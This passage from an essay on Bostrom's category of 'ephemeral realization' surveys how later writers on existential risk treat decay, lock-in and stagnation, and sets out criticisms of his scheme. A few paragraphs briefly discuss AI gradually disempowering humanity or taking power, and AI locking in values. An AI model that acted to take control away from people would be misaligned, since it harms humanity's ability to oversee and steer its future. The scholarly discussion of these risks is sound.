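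In his model, when two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins. The initial division of resources could therefore matter more than any later contest, which fits Bostrom's emphasis on how humanity reaches maturity.

Sandberg still warns against some forms of settlement. Colonists who lose contact before agreeing on good ground rules could cause major waste, and using resources before the universe has cooled could reduce what they can achieve by a factor of 10^30. A group that expected to lose its territory would have a strong reason to use its resources at once. Sandberg assumes that this fear would be groundless, because defenders could threaten to destroy their resources and leave an invader with a net loss. The threat would not deter an invader who wanted something other than resources. If territory were hard to defend, hasty consumption would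 be a far more serious danger than the fuel burned in the race.

### The cost of the remedy

A singleton could in principle prevent all three processes. Bostrom suggests it could hold together across space by giving every colonizer a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improved. It could also postpone distant settlement until it could do this reliably.

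But a singleton could itself be bad. Bostrom notes that when a single state fails, its people can leave, rivals can overtake it, and better-run countries can serve as models for reform. None of this could happen under a bad singleton. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate safely, since it would have no competitors to fall behind. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war the singleton was meant to prevent.

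In a note to the 2013 article, Bostrom accepts that coordination strong enough to monitor everyone continually or censor dangerous information indefinitely would itself create serious existential risks without adequate safeguards. A repressive world regime could keep humanity permanently stagnant, or bring it to maturity in a way that was just as badly flawed.

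## How later writers have used and replaced the term

Bostrom's work on existential risk is widely read, but few later writers seem to have used this term. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, count 1,046 citations of his 2002 and 2013 papers combined. Web searches for "ephemeral realization" return only copies of the 2013 article. Such searches do not reliably match exact phrases and can miss books, so other uses may exist.

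A citation is also weak evidence that an author uses the term. The economics database IDEAS lists about forty works that cite Bostrom's 2013 article, on subjects including asteroids, nuclear war, space tourism and co-authorship among Vietnamese social scientists. Even some authors who describe his ideas leave the category out. Cremer and Kemp list his four classes and name all three kinds of permanent stagnation, but neither kind of flawed realization. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes his measures of scope and severity, then adopts a definition from the philosopher Toby Ord.

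Bostrom returned to part of the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Assadi cites on the loss of consciousness among competing digital minds. This mechanism is easier to find in later work than the term "ephemeral realization".

### Broader terms for a lost future

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition covers a golden age that is certain to decay, since humanity's potential is already lost once nobody can prevent the decline. It also covers extinction and permanent collapse, so it does not single out such a golden age.

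Ord also divides permanent dystopias into those that nobody wants, those that a few people want and impose on everyone else, and those that most of the population wants. The first kind is the closest to Bostrom's example, because people can end up in it by failing to coordinate. But Ord's categories describe the bad world that results, and they do not require mature technology or an earlier good world.

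Another of Ord's terms, "existential risk factor", suits the fragile setups that Bostrom's wording handles badly. It means a situation that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, without necessarily being an existential risk itself. Political division at maturity would be a risk factor if humanity might still resolve it, but an existential catastrophe if it already made decline inevitable.

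Taggart (2023), in *Taking stock of systems for organizing existential and global catastrophic risks*, finds that writers classify risks by their consequences, their causes, or how they interact with human systems. Classifying risks by consequences helps people set priorities, while classifying them by causes helps people prevent disasters. Bostrom mostly classifies risks by their consequences, but his definition of ephemeral realization also specifies a cause.

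Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, complain that Bostrom's grid of scope and severity gives "little guidance" for telling existential risks apart, since they all fall in the same box. They adapt a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is how the two come into contact. An earthquake threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions could fail. Some vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the constant need for food and air. Others exist because people fail to act, act carelessly or keep a weakness on purpose, as when a state keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false.

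Liu and colleagues count the lack of effective global institutions as a vulnerability that comes from failing to act. That describes the fault in Bostrom's main example quite well, and helps explain how ordinary rivalry could do so much damage. But they look for vulnerabilities so that people can reduce them or adapt to them, and nobody can feasibly repair the fault in an ephemeral realization. Their slow "boring apocalypses" also don't have to follow a golden age, as the collapse in an ephemeral realization does.

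### Gradual decline

Assadi's "evolutionary future" is closer to Bostrom's mechanism, since it too results from competition, but it need not be bad. Assadi calls the bad cases "value erosion", Allan Dafoe's term for competition permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. The term can apply even to a future with some positive value, if that value falls far short of what was possible.

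Value erosion could begin long before technological maturity, but Assadi gives a reason to expect it later. When technology changes quickly, a practice rarely stays advantageous long enough to displace its rivals everywhere. If technological change slowed or stopped, the same practices could remain advantageous indefinitely, and selection would have time to spread them. Technology would change very little at maturity, so a civilization might flourish for a while and then decline as the effects of competition built up. That decline would be both value erosion and an ephemeral realization.

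Recent work on AI describes other kinds of gradual decline. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a sudden, decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human participation. As AI replaces that participation, these systems could stop serving people even if no machine ever seized power. Either process could happen before technological maturity and in a society that was not excellent to begin with.

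Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse and the loss of meaningful human influence over civilization's direction. They divide the chance of reaching at least one of them into two parts:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe)

Here "catastrophe" means a disaster on the scale of civilization, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if one happens. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, Q is 80 per cent, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 3 per cent. Catastrophes then contribute 2 percentage points and gradual processes contribute 3, for a total of 5 per cent. An analysis of disasters alone would miss more than half of that total.

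Permanent disempowerment can coexist with prosperity, so it too could look like a golden age to the people living through it. Factions that could never reunite might already be disempowered in this sense while they flourished, because nobody could steer civilization as a whole. But Sienicki and Sienicki focus on human influence, whereas Bostrom counts a machine civilization that began on Earth as part of humanity. If machines took control and used the future well, humans would have lost their influence, but Bostrom would not necessarily class the outcome as a flawed realization.

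### Lock-in

Recent writers on the long-term future often speak of "lock-in". Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, uses it for events that predictably affect the very long-run future. Extinction is the clearest case. A dictatorship might be another if technology made the dictator immortal, since many past dictatorships ended when the ruler died. *Beyond Existential Risk* urges people to influence the values, institutions and distributions of power that might be locked in this century.

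The idea that a bad start can be permanent is much older. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that if America's new institutions "set out wrong, they will never be able to return", except perhaps by accident.

Warnings about lock-in are usually about a bad state that persists, whereas ephemeral realization is about a good state that does not last. Both can occur in the same history, as when a civilization cannot keep its good values because it cannot escape its divisions. Locking in good values could also prevent an ephemeral realization. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to lock in such values, since they need not age, could preserve complex information about values indefinitely, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted.

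An exchange in the comments on Hutchinson's post shows how lock-in can depend on technology. A commenter argues that the first missions to other galaxies could fix the values of whatever civilization follows. Hutchinson replies that later, better probes might overtake the early ones. That reply would be much weaker at technological maturity, when few improvements would remain. A mature civilization that sent out its probes before settling its disagreements might have no way to correct the mistake.

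### Growing interest in outcomes other than extinction

Hutchinson mainly observes that longtermists, who give great weight to the very long-term future, now pay more attention to risks that would leave humanity alive, chiefly an extreme concentration of power. One reason Hutchinson suggests is that AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected, which makes extinction by an alien intelligence seem less likely. Another is that AI has progressed quickly but without a sudden jump, so ambitious people have time to plan how to control it while governments may not have time to adapt. The state of government in the United States adds to the worry. Hutchinson also suspects that part of the change comes from people following the general mood.

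The philosopher William MacAskill replied that even if AI took power from humanity, the human species would probably survive and AI would still settle space. He estimates a less than 1 per cent chance that something happens by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50 per cent chance that something meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization. Someone who accepts those figures has good reason to care about flawed futures.

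The evidence for a shift is thin. Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, wrote only seven months earlier that longtermists usually put extinction first in practice. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026 and warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. The respondents ranked the concentration of human power through AI first among nine areas, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. Space governance, which bears directly on Hanson's race for the cosmic commons, came last. MacAskill also estimated that AI safety still received perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on the concentration of power.

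If the shift is real, Bostrom's terminology had little to do with it. Hutchinson discusses extinction, the concentration of power and lock-in without using either of his subclasses of flawed realization.

### Criticisms of Bostrom's scheme

Torres criticized Bostrom's 2002 definition and a later grid of scope and severity, but not the four classes. Some of the objections still apply to ephemeral realization, though. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that people disagree about what humanity's "potential" is. A transhumanist might think we fulfil it by transcending our biology, and an anarcho-primitivist by returning to hunting and gathering. Torres sees no facts that could settle this disagreement, and Bostrom's normative classes are open to it too.

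Torres also finds the word "permanent" too strong, because it excludes a civilization that is crippled for billions of years and then recovers. The same objection applies to Bostrom's "perpetual dusk". If value could accrue evenly over 10 billion years, a dusk lasting 9.5 billion years would destroy 95 per cent of that value, whatever happened afterwards. "Irremediable" therefore works better if it means that nobody can repair the damage while most of the attainable value is still to come.

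In another of Torres's examples, engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist, which copies itself. The copies become superintelligent, kill everyone else and build a flourishing civilization across space. The 2002 definition does not count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life that began on Earth has kept its potential. Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims of an existential catastrophe as our current population or any future population that we care about. Under the 2013 classes, whether this counts as one depends on how valuable the copies' future is. If they flourished at first but their dogmas made decline inevitable, their history could be an ephemeral realization.

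Torres (2015), in *A New Typology of Risks*, objects that the grid confuses space with time. It treats "personal", "local", "global" and "transgenerational" as alternatives, but an inherited mutation can affect one person now and that person's descendants for ever. Torres would record separately how widely a harm spreads, how long it lasts and whether anyone survives it. However good a period had been at first, this scheme would group it with nuclear war and engineered pandemics if it ended in extinction, and with permanent totalitarian rule if it ended in a long decline without extinction.

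Cremer and Kemp object to defining existential risk by lost value at all, because this ties the field to one group's values. They identify three assumptions behind what they call the "techno-utopian approach": transhumanism, which sees value in going beyond human biology; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which gives overwhelming weight to the far future. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, and total utilitarians would be a small part of that group. They also point out that under Bostrom's definition, a society that lived equitably and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe.

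That society is a case of permanent stagnation. Flawed realization, which Bostrom openly calls normative, can accommodate other values more easily. An egalitarian could apply it to a golden age whose institutions were certain to become tyrannical. Cremer and Kemp see an advantage in Bostrom's explicit commitments, because readers can challenge them more easily than assumptions hidden in an abstract word like "potential".

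Bostrom also appeals to ethical views other than utilitarianism, such as a duty to preserve and pass on what our ancestors left us. Cremer and Kemp reply that such duties explain why many moral theories would oppose extinction, but not why they would place most value in the far future. This reply is especially strong against ephemeral realization. A duty to pass on civilization could be a reason to condemn people who let a good state decay, but calling a million-year golden age a catastrophe because it could have lasted 10,000 times longer requires a theory that gives enormous weight to those later years.

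Cremer and Kemp propose separating the scientific study of risks from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Researchers could then examine whether a set of institutions is likely to last without first agreeing on how bad its loss would be.

### Why the term may not have spread

There is no direct evidence of why so few writers use the term, but several explanations are plausible. Bostrom gave it only one paragraph, and readers who wanted a general account of existential risk could adopt his definition without the subclasses. The distinction between ephemeral realization and subsequent ruination is also very fine.

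Some readers may have doubted they could do anything about the problem. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade over centuries. Assadi adds that if competition shapes history more than deliberate choices do, we should doubt that we can prevent value erosion by making good choices.

The rival terms are also easier to apply to the present. A writer can warn about destructive competition, weak institutions or a lasting dictatorship without asking readers to imagine a civilization with nearly the best possible technology.
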